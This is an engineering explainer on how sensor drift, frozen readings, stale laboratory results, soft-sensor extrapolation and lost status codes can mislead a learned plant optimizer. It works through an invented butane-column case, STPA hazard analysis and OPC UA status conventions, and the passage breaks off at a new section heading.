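# Measurement and soft-sensor quality in AI optimizers that set targets for industrial plants

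## How a plant optimizer sees the process it controls

Automatic controllers in chemical plants, refineries and utilities hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at target values called setpoints. A supervisory optimizer is software that chooses some of those setpoints to meet an economic or energy goal, such as making the same product with less steam. A "learned" optimizer uses a model of the plant, or a policy for acting on it, that was fitted to data. The optimizer's only information about the process comes from instrument readings, software estimates of quantities that no instrument measures directly, and results from a laboratory or an automatic analyser. Any of these can be wrong or out of date, in which case the optimizer chooses setpoints for conditions that differ from those in the plant.

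### From instrument to optimizer

The smallest unit of plant control is the loop. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the command. In a refinery or chemical plant, a distributed control system (DCS) reads the instruments, runs these loops and passes data to higher-level systems.

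Engineers often stack control loops so that one sets the target, or setpoint, of the next. *Practical Process Control Part 23*, by the control consultant Myke King, gives a typical example from a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. A product quality controller adjusts the setpoint of a temperature controller on one of the column's trays. The temperature controller adjusts the setpoint of a flow controller on the steam to the reboiler, the heater at the column's base.

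The same principle organises the whole plant. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) divides plant control into a regulatory layer that keeps the process steady, a supervisory layer that tracks the economically important variables, and an optimization layer that minimises the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products. Each layer sends setpoints to the one below it and, by Skogestad's rule of thumb, should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly. A simple loop covers 98.2% of a setpoint change within four of its time constants, so the lower layer has nearly finished one move before the upper layer makes another. The optimizer can therefore assume that the plant will reach the setpoints it chooses, but the loops will follow a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one.

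*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a conventional arrangement in which a real-time optimization program picks production targets every few hours or days. A model predictive controller, which plans its moves with a dynamic model of the plant, implements those targets, and the regulatory layer acts within seconds. Machine learning can replace either of the upper two programs by supplying the setpoints or the control law. According to Skogestad, most plants have no optimization layer, and people do that work by hand or engineers build it into the control layer. A learned optimizer may therefore be taking over a job that no software did before. Apart from these layers, a safety instrumented system, often independent of the basic control system, brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

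The cheapest way to run a process is usually at some limit, such as the most throughput a compressor can handle or the most impurity a customer will accept. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, calls a limit "active" when the best steady operation at current prices and disturbances is exactly at that limit. If the plant must not cross a limit even briefly, engineers add a margin, called back-off. A good optimizer therefore spends much of its time at a limit with only the back-off as a margin, and an error larger than the back-off can push the plant past the limit.

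### Instrument readings and their faults

Instruments frequently measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. In a 2025 talk, Andrew Weaver, a control engineer at ExxonMobil, described a plant database that holds a value for every sensor every minute. The delay is normally seconds to a few minutes. Many instruments also send a status with each value that marks it as good, uncertain or bad.

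A reading can be wrong in several ways. One is *sensor bias*, a constant offset from the true value. For example, if a technician pushes a thermocouple (a temperature sensor made of two joined wires) only partway into its pocket, it sits in a cooler spot and reads low by about the same amount every day.

Drift is an offset that grows slowly. In thermocouples, it comes from metallurgical changes in the wires during use, which alter the voltage even when the temperature stays the same, according to the University of Cambridge's *Drift*. Its example is a bare wire held at 500°C, far hotter than a tray in a butane column, so the drift rate in the column could be quite different.

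*Noise* is rapid scatter around the true value. According to a manual from the instrument maker Yokogawa, pumps, compressors and blowers make the pressure in a pipe fluctuate. Transmitters normally average these fluctuations out, according to Hankey's *Developments in impulse line blocking diagnosis* (2010), but the fluctuations are a useful sign that the instrument is still in contact with the process.

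A *frozen reading* has stopped following the process. Pressure transmitters usually connect to the pipe through a narrow tube called an impulse line. If solids or ice plug the tube, they trap the pressure of that moment, and the transmitter can keep sending the same plausible value. Emerson, another instrument maker, warns that the user typically does not know the line is blocked. It also cites a European survey which estimated that 60% of heat-tracing systems, which are meant to keep such lines from freezing, were not working properly. Emerson sells a diagnostic for this fault, so the figure deserves some caution, but the mechanism is not in dispute. *Troubleshooting pressure gauges and impulse lines* points out that a closed isolation valve has the same effect.

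### Laboratory and analyser results

Many commercial and safety limits concern the product's composition, which ordinary instruments do not measure. Someone has to take a sample and test it, or an analyser has to do so automatically.

Laboratory samples are infrequent. In Weaver's talk, one laboratory value arrives every two hours and another every few days; King's *Practical Process Control Part 21* mentions a result "maybe once per day". The process can shift between samples without the laboratory record showing it. Results also come back long after the sample was taken, and the recorded sampling time may be wrong. According to King's *Practical Process Control Part 22*, laboratory databases often record the scheduled sampling time rather than the actual one. Pharmaceutical plants commonly avoid this with a switch at the sampling point that logs the time automatically. Laboratories also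 make errors, and people mix up samples.

On-stream analysers give more frequent results, but King, in *Practical Process Control Part 20*, considers them expensive, slow and not very reliable. A typical chromatograph on the top product of a distillation column has a dead time (the wait before any change shows) eight times as long as the lag over which the response then develops. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) reports that analysers are also often out of service, but its sources for this are from the 1990s.

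A well-known dataset from a real debutanizer, a column that strips butane out of gasoline or naphtha, shows where the delay comes from. The plant has no butane analyser on the column's bottom stream. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) explains that the chromatograph sits on the top product of another column further downstream, so the material has to travel there before its butane is measured. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) reports a sensor reading every 6 minutes and a 45-minute delay in the butane measurement. To match each butane value with the conditions that produced it, the researchers shifted the values by eight readings, or 48 minutes.

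A *stale value* is one still in use although the plant has changed since the measurement. It can mislead even though it is correct for the material it describes. An analyser that works in batches holds its last result until the next analysis is finished, so a chart of its output looks like a staircase. This happens even when every part is working, so a stale value can carry a good status.

### Soft sensors

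Engineers fill the gaps between results with soft sensors, also called inferential or virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity from other measurements. A soft sensor for butane content might use a tray temperature and the column pressure. The DCS already has both every minute, so the soft sensor can produce an estimate every minute.

Most soft sensors are built by regression on past data. King demonstrates the method on three points, with measurements of 2, 3 and 7 and corresponding property values of 3, 9 and 12. The straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors is property = 2 + 1.5 × measurement. It accounts for 75% of the variation in the property but misses every point. At a measurement of 3, for example, it predicts 6.5, while the true value is 9. A soft sensor built this way uses laboratory results as the property values, one or more process readings as the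 measurements, and many more points.

Weaver describes building a soft sensor for a column that separates propane from butane. The engineer collects 6 to 18 months of readings and pairs each laboratory result with the average of every reading over a set period, here 60 minutes. Next the engineer removes periods when the unit was shut down or badly upset, and combines raw readings into physically meaningful quantities. One of these is a "pressure-compensated" temperature, which is a better guide to composition than temperature alone because it corrects for the effect of pressure on boiling points. Weaver deliberately settles for a final model with only two inputs and a modest fit, because each extra input adds an instrument whose failure would disable the soft sensor. Strongly correlated inputs add a further risk, since a model that uses them can predict well on the collected data and then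 fail once a controller acts on its output.

The choice of input can also let feedback bypass the process. Some soft sensors use the setpoint of a temperature loop instead of the measured temperature, because a setpoint carries no noise. King points out that when a controller above that loop moves the setpoint, the estimate changes at once, before anything has happened in the column. This change looks like a response from the plant but comes only from the soft sensor's calculation.

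A soft sensor passes on the faults of its inputs, and it can also become inaccurate when the relation it models changes. For example, as the catalyst in a reactor loses activity, the same temperature gives a different product. Engineers compensate with a bias update, in which they compare an earlier estimate with a laboratory or analyser result and correct the sensor's output accordingly. They also have to rebuild the model from time to time.

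The other weakness is in the historical data used to build the model. Operators are good at keeping a product on specification, so the data cluster around normal operation. King plots a soft sensor for the propane left in a butane product and shows that its estimate of 4% at a tray temperature of 92°C, away from the cluster, deserves very little confidence. An optimizer is useful because it moves the plant away from where operators used to run it, but this can take the plant outside the region where the soft sensor had data.

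King reports that audits by his consultancy suggest well over half of installed soft sensors would do more for profit if the plant switched them off. He gives no counts, and plants that call in a consultant may not be typical. One soft sensor could read 50% when the true value was anywhere from 30% to 70%, yet King found that it got the direction of 90% of changes right. That is useful to an operator who wants early warning of a change, but not enough for an optimizer that pushes a product up to a fixed limit, which needs the level as well as the direction.

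Learned optimizers add more fitted models. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes the system that the supplier Imubit installed at the Big West refinery in Utah, starting with a debutanizer. The developers first build soft sensors from years of operating and laboratory data. They then fit a deep neural network to plant history, use it as a simulator, and train the controller in it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its actions by trial and reward. The estimate of the plant's current state and the model of how the plant will respond are therefore both fitted to data. In the hazard analysis method STPA, the two together make up the optimizer's process model, meaning its internal representation of the plant.

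### An example: the butane column

An example with ordinary equipment and invented numbers shows the consequences of these errors. A distillation column removes butane from naphtha, a light petroleum liquid. The naphtha then goes to a storage tank at atmospheric pressure. Butane evaporates readily, so the more of it stays in the naphtha, the higher the naphtha's vapour pressure. That pressure must stay below 60 kPa, or flammable vapour escapes from the tank.

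The limit's value is realistic. *Evaluation of Reid and True Vapor Pressures* (Binous and Kammoun, 2005) gives a specification for stabilized gasoline of 10 to 12 psia, or about 69 to 83 kPa, in the standard Reid test at 37.8°C. Losses from a real tank depend on the vapour pressure at the storage temperature (*How to Estimate Reid Vapor Pressure (RVP) of Blends*), but the example leaves this out and uses a single limit.

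No instrument on the column measures vapour pressure, so a soft sensor estimates it from a tray temperature and the column pressure. At a given column pressure, a cooler tray means more butane in the liquid, so the estimate rises as the measured temperature falls. *Development of Soft Sensors for Debutanizer Product Quality Estimation and Control* describes a similar approach that engineers used for gasoline at the Sisak refinery in Croatia. An operator samples the naphtha every 12 hours, and the laboratory result arrives 4 hours later. The newest result is therefore for naphtha that left the column 4 to 16 hours earlier.

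To save steam, the supervisory optimizer lowers the reboiler temperature setpoint a little, and the DCS cuts the steam flow until the reboiler reaches the new temperature. Less butane boils off, the tray cools, and the estimated vapour pressure rises. The optimizer repeats this step until the estimate reaches the 60 kPa limit. Between laboratory results, the estimate is the only indication in its data of the actual vapour pressure.

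## Tracing hazards from bad feedback with STPA

The butane column can send naphtha above its 60 kPa limit to the tank even when no part is broken. If the soft sensor's estimate is too low, the optimizer lowers the reboiler temperature setpoint, which is correct given that estimate, and the DCS carries out the change accurately.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, treats accidents as failures of control. It covers both broken parts and commands that are harmful because the controller's information is wrong. Most traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which analysts divide a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the results.

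The handbook's examples include the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that software could shut off the descent engines. The legs shook as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors registered this as touchdown. The software then shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though both the sensors and the software did what their specifications required.

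### The four steps

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the butane column, one loss is a fire at the storage tank. The matching hazard, H-1, is that naphtha with a vapour pressure above 60 kPa enters the tank.

In the second step of STPA, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers and processes in which commands run downward and feedback runs upward. The supervisory optimizer sits above the DCS, which sits above the column. Operators and engineers belong in the diagram too, because they also give commands and receive feedback.

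The third step is a list of unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller withholds it when the process needs it, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context that makes it unsafe and the hazard it can cause. This is the entry that the rest of the example follows:

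*The supervisory optimizer provides a lower reboiler temperature setpoint when the naphtha's vapour pressure is already at its limit [H-1].*

The context in an unsafe control action has to be the true state of the plant. Leveson and Thomas warn against including "when it incorrectly believes", because that confuses the action with one of its causes. They also keep an action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail. A vapour alarm at the tank would therefore not remove this entry.

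Analysts can invert each entry to get a constraint. Here, the optimizer must not lower the setpoint when the vapour pressure is at its limit. No instrument measures the vapour pressure, so the optimizer cannot follow this constraint directly. The fourth step examines how the optimizer could violate it.

### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes the causes of an unsafe control action or a hazard. Analysts ask why the controller would give an unsafe command and why the plant might carry out a safe command badly or not at all.

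Leveson and Thomas give four groups of reasons for an unsafe command: the controller itself fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its process model does not match reality. They then list four ways in which the process model can go wrong:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback, such as a tray temperature that reads too high.
- It receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it. For example, software may match a correct laboratory result with the wrong hour of operation.
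- It does not receive feedback when it needs it, because the feedback is late or never arrives. This is especially dangerous if the controller fills the gap with a default value.
- The necessary feedback does not exist. The column has no vapour pressure instrument, so this applies from the start.

If a scenario involves bad feedback, the analyst has to explain what caused it. The controller may never receive the value a sensor sends, or a transmission error may change it. The sensor may respond badly because it has lost power, has the wrong configuration or has degraded with age. Even a sensor in perfect condition may be unable to provide what the controller needs. Leveson and Thomas include in this last category sensors that report correct but misleading information. Their example is a wheel-speed sensor with no fault, which reads zero because the brakes have locked the wheels while the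 aircraft is still sliding along the runway.

The STPA Handbook treats a scenario as unfinished until it identifies a cause that someone can act on. "The braking computer does not receive the touchdown signal" still needs an explanation, such as wheels that skid on a wet runway and turn too slowly, or a filter that delays the speed signal. The handbook also advises against bare lists of causes such as "sensor failure" and "delay", because they hide combinations. On the butane column, a slight thermocouple drift and a late laboratory result may each be harmless alone but cause harm together.

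### Four classes of scenario

This last step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. Practitioners said that the search for unsafe control actions worked well but that the search for scenarios felt improvised. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a more formal procedure. For each unsafe control action, the analyst fills in a template for each of four classes of scenario, looks for broad solutions, and only then adds detail to both. Some solutions can therefore shape the design before the details are worked out.

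In class 1, the controller's input shows the true state, but the controller still gives the unsafe command. On the butane column, the estimated and actual vapour pressures are both 60 kPa, and the optimizer still lowers the setpoint. Perhaps an engineer mistyped the limit as 65 kPa, or perhaps training rewarded saving steam more than it penalised a small violation.

In class 2, the input does not adequately show the true state. The vapour pressure is 60 kPa but the estimate reads 57, so the optimizer's data show 3 kPa of room that does not exist.

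Class 3 covers the path from the controller to the process. The optimizer does not lower the setpoint, but the DCS receives a lower one, for example because a command from an hour ago arrives late. In class 4, no lower setpoint reaches the process, but the process behaves as if one had. For example, the reboiler cools because the steam supply weakens.

Where engineers should look for the cause depends on whether the scenario is class 1 or class 2. In class 1, they look inside the optimizer, at its limits, training and logic. In class 2, even extensive testing of the optimizer alone could reveal no fault, because each of its moves suits the inputs it received. Under Thomas's stopping rule, a class 1 analysis ends at the controller's boundary once it has identified the input that would trigger the unsafe command. Class 2 covers where that input came from.

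Engineers can still fix a bad feedback problem without changing the sensor that caused it. For the lander's false touchdown signal, a class 2 problem, Thomas suggests adding a second indication from the radar altimeter, or having the software ignore very short signals. On the column, engineers could leave the soft sensor unchanged and give the optimizer a larger back-off from the limit.

To find causes that involve no failure, the analyst asks what a working sensor must have received to produce the misleading output. A working leg sensor on the lander signals touchdown when vibration passes a threshold. The analyst therefore asks specialists what could make the legs vibrate that much in the air, and the answers include the legs unfolding and the parachute's jolt. Thomas reports that specialists on one real project took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes of this sort, including a quantity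 estimated from unsuitable data and feedback that was out of date because of a delay. A soft sensor with slow laboratory results can have both problems.

Thomas lists 14 evaluations of the procedure between 2016 and 2024, in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars, communications and software. He reports that in every one, the procedure revealed critical scenarios or causes that earlier work had overlooked. He also credits it with revealing catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification, and safety deficiencies in nuclear plant controls that the licensing process had missed. But the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out.

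These results are encouraging, but they do not measure how much the procedure misses. A second analysis of any system is likely to find something the first did not, and Thomas describes no comparison in which a similar team spent the same time using the older method. Six of the 14 evaluations are theses from MIT, where he works. None concerns a refinery or a chemical plant.

### A separate box for the soft sensor

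An analyst could draw the soft sensor as one more sensor between the column and the optimizer. The analyst would then check whether the sensor works and would usually conclude that it does, since the software runs and produces a number every minute.

A soft sensor is more like a controller than a thermocouple because it computes its output from several inputs and a model of the process. It sends no commands to the column, but its output largely determines the optimizer's next command. It therefore needs its own box in the control structure. For the butane column, the inputs to that box are the tray temperature and column pressure, each with its status, and the laboratory results with their sampling times. The box's process model consists of the fitted relation and the current bias update. Its output is the estimate, ideally with its own status.

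The analyst can now ask the same questions about both the optimizer and the soft sensor. For the optimizer, every low estimate is a class 2 problem. For the soft sensor, a low estimate may come from a wrong input, which is also class 2, or from a bad model with correct inputs, which corresponds to class 1. New thermocouples would help only in the first case. The engineers who choose the soft sensor's data and refit its model belong above it in the diagram, because their decisions determine the fitted relation.

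### Five scenarios in the butane column

The five scenarios are possible causes of the same unsafe control action, and their numbers are invented. In each, the true vapour pressure is 60 kPa when the optimizer first lowers the setpoint.

#### A drifting thermocouple

The tray thermocouple drifts over several months until it reads 1.5°C too high, which lowers the soft sensor's estimate to 57 kPa. The optimizer lowers the reboiler setpoint in small steps, the tray cools, and the estimate climbs to 60 kPa while the true value exceeds the limit. The thermocouple's status stays good because its readings are plausible and follow every change in the process. A drift in the other direction would make the estimate too high, and the plant would waste steam but stay within the limit.

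#### A frozen reading marked good

The narrow tube to the pressure transmitter plugs when the column is at 7.0 bar, and the column pressure later rises to 7.3 bar. The transmitter accurately reports the 7.0 bar trapped in the tube, so its information is correct but misleading. At a given tray temperature, a higher pressure means more butane in the liquid. The soft sensor still uses the lower pressure, so it underestimates the butane, and the optimizer lowers the setpoint. Asking Thomas's question, how a working transmitter can receive 7.0 bar when the column is at 7.3 bar, leads to the plugged tube.

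A frozen tray temperature reading would be worse. Each cut in steam would cool the tray, but the reading would not change, so the estimate would never reach 60. The optimizer would keep lowering the setpoint until it reached another limit.

#### A soft sensor outside its training range

In this scenario every instrument is accurate. Engineers fitted the soft sensor to two years of data in which operators kept the vapour pressure between 50 and 56 kPa. The optimizer has since moved the column closer to the limit, where the tray is cooler than it ever was in those data. There the vapour pressure rises faster with cooling than the fitted line does, so the estimate is 58 kPa when the true value is 60. The optimizer takes another step, which moves the column further from the data.

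#### A mistimed laboratory result

A sample is scheduled for 06:00, but the operator is busy and takes it at 07:30. In those 90 minutes the vapour pressure falls from 58 to 54 kPa. The laboratory correctly measures 54 kPa and sends the result at 11:30, but the database records the scheduled time as the sampling time. The bias update therefore compares 54 with the soft sensor's estimate for 06:00, which was a correct 58, and subtracts 4 kPa from every later estimate. By 11:30 the vapour pressure is back up to 60 kPa, but the update has lowered the soft sensor's estimate from a correct 60 to 56, and the optimizer lowers the setpoint.

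A correctly timestamped result can also mislead. If a new feed reaches the column at 09:00 and the soft sensor's estimate for it is wrong, the 07:30 sample cannot reveal the error, because it only shows that the estimate was right four hours before the result arrived.

#### A bad status lost in transfer

A wire in the tray thermocouple breaks. The DCS detects the fault, marks the temperature bad and holds the last good value so that its own loops do not act on a false reading. The link to the optimizer's computer copies the value but not the status, so the soft sensor keeps calculating from a steady, plausible temperature. As with the frozen temperature, the estimate no longer responds when the tray cools, and the optimizer's data contain no sign that it should not take another step.

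If the link passed on the bad status and the optimizer ignored it, the outcome in the column would be the same. But that would be a class 1 scenario, and engineers would need to repair the optimizer's logic rather than the link.

### From scenarios to requirements

A finished scenario includes a true state, a fault and a wrong move, which are most of what a test requires. In the table below, "hold" means the optimizer must not lower the reboiler setpoint. The thresholds are again invented, and a plant would have to set its own.

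| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting thermocouple | If two thermocouples on the tray differ by more than 1°C, the optimizer must hold. | In a simulation, add a slowly growing offset to one thermocouple. The setpoint must stop falling once the difference passes 1°C. |
| Frozen reading marked good | If the pressure reading shows almost no scatter for 10 minutes, the soft sensor must mark its estimate bad and the optimizer must hold. | Replay plant data with the pressure fixed from a chosen minute onward. The hold must begin within 11 minutes. |
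| Soft sensor outside its training range | If the combination of temperature and pressure lies outside the fitted data, the soft sensor must mark its estimate uncertain and the optimizer must hold. | Enter pairs from inside and outside the data, including pairs in which each value is ordinary but the combination is new. |
| Mistimed laboratory result | If the estimate moved by more than 1 kPa within two hours of the recorded sampling time, the soft sensor must not use the result for a bias update. | Replay a fall of 4 kPa and enter a result whose recorded time is 90 minutes early. The bias must not change. |
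| Bad status lost in transfer | The soft sensor must treat a value without a status as bad, and must mark its estimate bad if any input is bad. The optimizer must then hold. | Mark each input bad at the DCS, one at a time. The optimizer must hold within one cycle. |

The requirements also have weaknesses, and the analyst can look for these in the same way. Two thermocouples of the same type and age may drift together, which keeps the difference between them small. The scatter check fails if the transmitter smooths out normal fluctuations before sending the reading. The rule for laboratory results also discards good results whenever the column has been unsteady, which may be when the soft sensor most needs correcting.

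A hold can also be unsafe. If the vapour pressure is already at 62 kPa when the optimizer detects a bad input, the column needs a higher setpoint, and an optimizer that stops fails to send a necessary command. The analyst therefore has to return to the third step and check the new rule against the four types of unsafe control action. One option is to raise the setpoint by a fixed amount after a set time without good feedback, which uses more steam but moves the column away from the limit.

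### Studies of industrial and learned systems

The butane column is an invented example, and published analyses of comparable systems are scarce. *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020) examines a similar control structure at a plant that supplies chilled water to a group of buildings. A contractor's energy management system combines data from the plant's DCS with weather, fuel prices and market prices, and uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points. The paper lists this system as a separate controller, alongside the DCS and the operators. However, the system only makes recommendations, whereas a supervisory optimizer writes setpoints directly, and the paper analyzes the hazards from attackers rather than from faulty instruments.

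They also write out a process model for the chiller's local controller, with eight variables such as whether the water temperature is below, at or above its setpoint and whether the flow is within limits. None of them records how old a reading is or whether it is trustworthy. In the butane column's optimizer, the same omission would hide at least two of the five scenarios, because a held temperature would look the same as a live one.

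*Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez, 2025) analyses the control of molten steel in a casting mould at a steel plant in Algeria. A radioactive detector measures the level, and a conventional controller changes the speed at which the solidifying steel leaves the mould. The paper identifies 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios, 12 of which involve a wrong or late measurement. It proposes remedies but does not test them by simulation or experiment.

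An analysis of a learned system gives a similar proportion. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) studied a tool at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation for space programmes. The tool uses two language-processing models to search managers' weekly reports for risks that could affect several customers. Of the 69 loss scenarios that could lead to unsafe control actions, Crombie and Byrne attribute 25 to inadequate feedback and 19 to flaws in a process model.

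Both counts show that when analysts follow STPA's prompts, feedback problems make up a large part of what they find, even in a tool with no physical sensors. Neither count measures how often bad feedback causes trouble in practice, because scenarios are listed when an analyst thinks of them, and a fault that happens weekly counts the same as one that never happens. The counts also depend on how analysts generate and group scenarios. Crombie and Byrne generated another 39 scenarios by writing three for each of 13 control structures. Their three groups add up to 83, not 69, so some scenarios may belong to more than one group.

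*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers, mainly about vehicles, ships and robots, and none of the systems in its table is a process plant. All but two of the papers model only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues object that the root cause of a learned component's failure can lie in how people collected the data or trained the model. This is true of the soft sensor outside its training range. A diagram of the running plant shows accurate instruments and working software, but the cause lies in the two years of data that the engineers chose. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds control loops for data preparation, training and testing, and analyzes the model layer by layer.

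*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, on the grounds that STPA's steps fit engineered components better than trained neural policies. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues offer prompts that help analysts find AI-specific causes. They point out that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard, as the butane optimizer does in all five scenarios.

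### Objections to the method

STPA deliberately gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities of failure make sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. They describe STPA as a worst-case method. Their argument is strong for the optimizer's logic, which makes the same wrong move whenever it gets the same inputs. It is weaker for thermocouples and impulse lines, which wear out and plug at rates a plant could record. A manager who can afford either a second thermocouple or a switch that logs sampling times cannot tell from the five scenarios which to buy first.

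Some analysts also rank their STPA findings. Larit and colleagues multiplied probability and severity scores from the steel plant's existing risk assessment. A failure to correct the mould level scored 4 × 5 = 20, the highest on their list. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) also addresses ranking, in a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically. Such scores help analysts decide what to work on first, but they are no more reliable than the judgements used to assign them.

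The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the steel study, the table of safety requirements misplaces two scenarios. It assigns one involving a miscalibrated sensor to a group whose remedies are faster controller hardware and better software, and one involving a programming error to a group that calls for sensor calibration. Analysts using STPA are supposed to keep a trace from each scenario to its requirement, but the method cannot ensure that they check it. Thomas says that the formal procedure makes results more consistent and less dependent on the individual. This is plausible, but his list of evaluations includes no measure of it.

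Opinions differ on how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas report that it took much less time and money than traditional methods in comparisons, and found everything those methods found and more. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Leveson and Thomas are comparing STPA with other hazard analyses, while Hong and colleagues have in mind software teams that would otherwise do none. In Hong and colleagues' own trial, even a simple application that recommends walking trails produced a list of 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. A language model did most of the listing, but people still had to judge what was relevant.

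Harel (2026) raises a more basic objection in *STPD*. He argues that STPA assumes engineers can largely identify the hazardous scenarios at design time, and that this no longer holds for systems whose components adapt and whose conditions keep changing. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the chiller controller, one variable with three values and seven with two already give 384 combinations. Harel proposes that engineers define a limited set of permitted operating scenarios and that the system check continuously whether it is still in one of them. If it cannot determine whether it is, it would switch to a safe mode that allows only conservative actions.

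Leveson and Thomas say that STPA should be used for operation as well as design, and that its results should include operational safety requirements, a list of assumptions to monitor, and leading indicators, which are early signs that risk is rising. For the butane column, two such assumptions are that the tray temperature stays within the range of the soft sensor's data and that operators take samples at the recorded times. By monitoring both, plant staff can notice that the STPA analysis has gone out of date, even if nobody foresaw why.

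The four classes also reduce the need for foresight. The broad class 2 scenario is that the vapour pressure is at its limit and the estimate does not show it. This covers every cause of a low estimate, including those nobody has thought of, so a remedy at that level, such as an independent vapour pressure analyser that can stop the optimizer, also works against unknown causes. Harel's objection applies more strongly to the refined scenarios, such as the five above, because they cover only the causes someone thought of, and no rule shows when the list is complete.

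Harel's alternative would still be vulnerable to bad feedback. He acknowledges that the framework still needs empirical validation and does not solve the problem of defective sensors. A continuous check can only compare the signals it receives. In the scenario with the lost status, the temperature is steady and plausible and the estimate agrees with it, so the check would show the column operating normally.

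## What signal checks and status codes can catch

In the last of the butane column's five scenarios, the DCS marks a broken thermocouple's reading as bad, but the link to the optimizer's computer drops the mark. Industry standards are meant to prevent this by defining which faults an instrument should detect in itself and how a label for those faults should accompany each value. Although the standards are good evidence of what plants are meant to do, they only weakly indicate what any particular plant does.

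### From the transmitter to the optimizer's inputs

The tray temperature begins its journey in a transmitter, which turns the thermocouple's voltage into a temperature. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, publishes a recommendation called NE 107 on how such devices should diagnose themselves. The current edition, according to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* (2017), also requests that devices indicate a change of status immediately. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, has adopted the NE 107 categories. Besides "normal", the OPC Foundation's *4.5.4 DeviceHealth Interface* lists four:

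- *Failure*: the device or something attached to it malfunctions.
- *Check function*: someone is testing or reconfiguring the device, or has entered a substitute value.
- *Off-spec*: the device operates outside its specified range, or its internal diagnostics find a deviation.
- *Maintenance required*: the signal is still valid, but wear or deposits will soon affect it.

Self-diagnosis detects broken wires and failed electronics well, but it is less reliable for wrong readings that look plausible. Control Global's *NE 107 Introduction to Self-monitoring and Diagnostic Recommendations for Field Devices* (2023), a summary by a transmitter manufacturer, states that self-monitoring can never detect every fault and that comparison with other field devices is outside the scope of NE 107. A transmitter with one thermocouple therefore has no second reading to check against, so its status can stay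 "normal" while the thermocouple drifts by 1.5°C.

Even a correct diagnosis may not reach the optimizer. The OPC Foundation's standard stores a device's health in a separate variable from the temperature it measures, so a program that reads only the temperature misses the diagnosis. An undated trade article, Process Technology Online's *More efficient maintenance of field devices*, reports that most asset management systems, which plants use to plan maintenance, had implemented NE 107, but only some control systems had. Maintenance staff may therefore get a warning that the optimizer does not. Older devices send a status with each value, but the translation table in the OPC Foundation's *6.8.1.3 Classic Status* converts "maintenance required" to a plain "good" in the main status code and keeps the warning in a second set of codes.

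The DCS can pass the value on through a server that follows OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's standard. The foundation's *7.11 DataValue* defines a package with the value, a status code and two timestamps. Any program that receives the package must at least check whether the status is good, uncertain or bad before using the value. But a server that does not support status information must return "good", so a good status can mean either that the value passed its checks or that there were no checks.

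A value typed in by hand can also have a "good" status code. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists "good, local override" for cases where someone has disconnected an input and forced a value. It also lists an "uncertain" code for a manually overwritten value, so two very similar actions can produce different labels. An optimizer that checks only for "good" would treat the forced value as a live measurement.

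Neither timestamp reliably shows how old a measurement is. The source timestamp records when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp records when the server last received the value or determined that it was accurate. In the standard's example, a device checks a value every half second and last sent a change three minutes ago. The server treats silence as "no change" and refreshes its timestamp every half second, so the source timestamp is old and the server timestamp is fresh. A plugged tube to a pressure transmitter produces the same combination. The status codes do not help either, because the standard leaves the receiving program to detect stale data from the timestamps.

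Laboratory results can also carry the wrong time. If a naphtha sample is taken at 07:30 and its result reaches the plant's database at 11:30, software that timestamps the result on arrival makes it look four hours newer than it is. The database needs a separate field for the sampling time, and each program that later passes on the result has to copy that field.

More of the status can be lost when data leave the control system. OPC UA values often travel as JSON, a text format common in web software, and the OPC Foundation's *5.4.2.18 DataValue* omits the status field when the status is good. Cognite's *Reference*, for an industrial data platform, likewise treats a missing status as "good". If a faulty link deletes a "bad" status, the receiving program cannot tell the value from a good one. The butane column's soft sensor is required to treat a value without a status as bad, but applying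 that rule directly to the JSON message would reject every good reading. The program that decodes the message therefore has to write out "good" before the rule is applied. The rule would still miss a status lost before decoding, so the sending program needs to include the status every time.

### How stored data differ from live data

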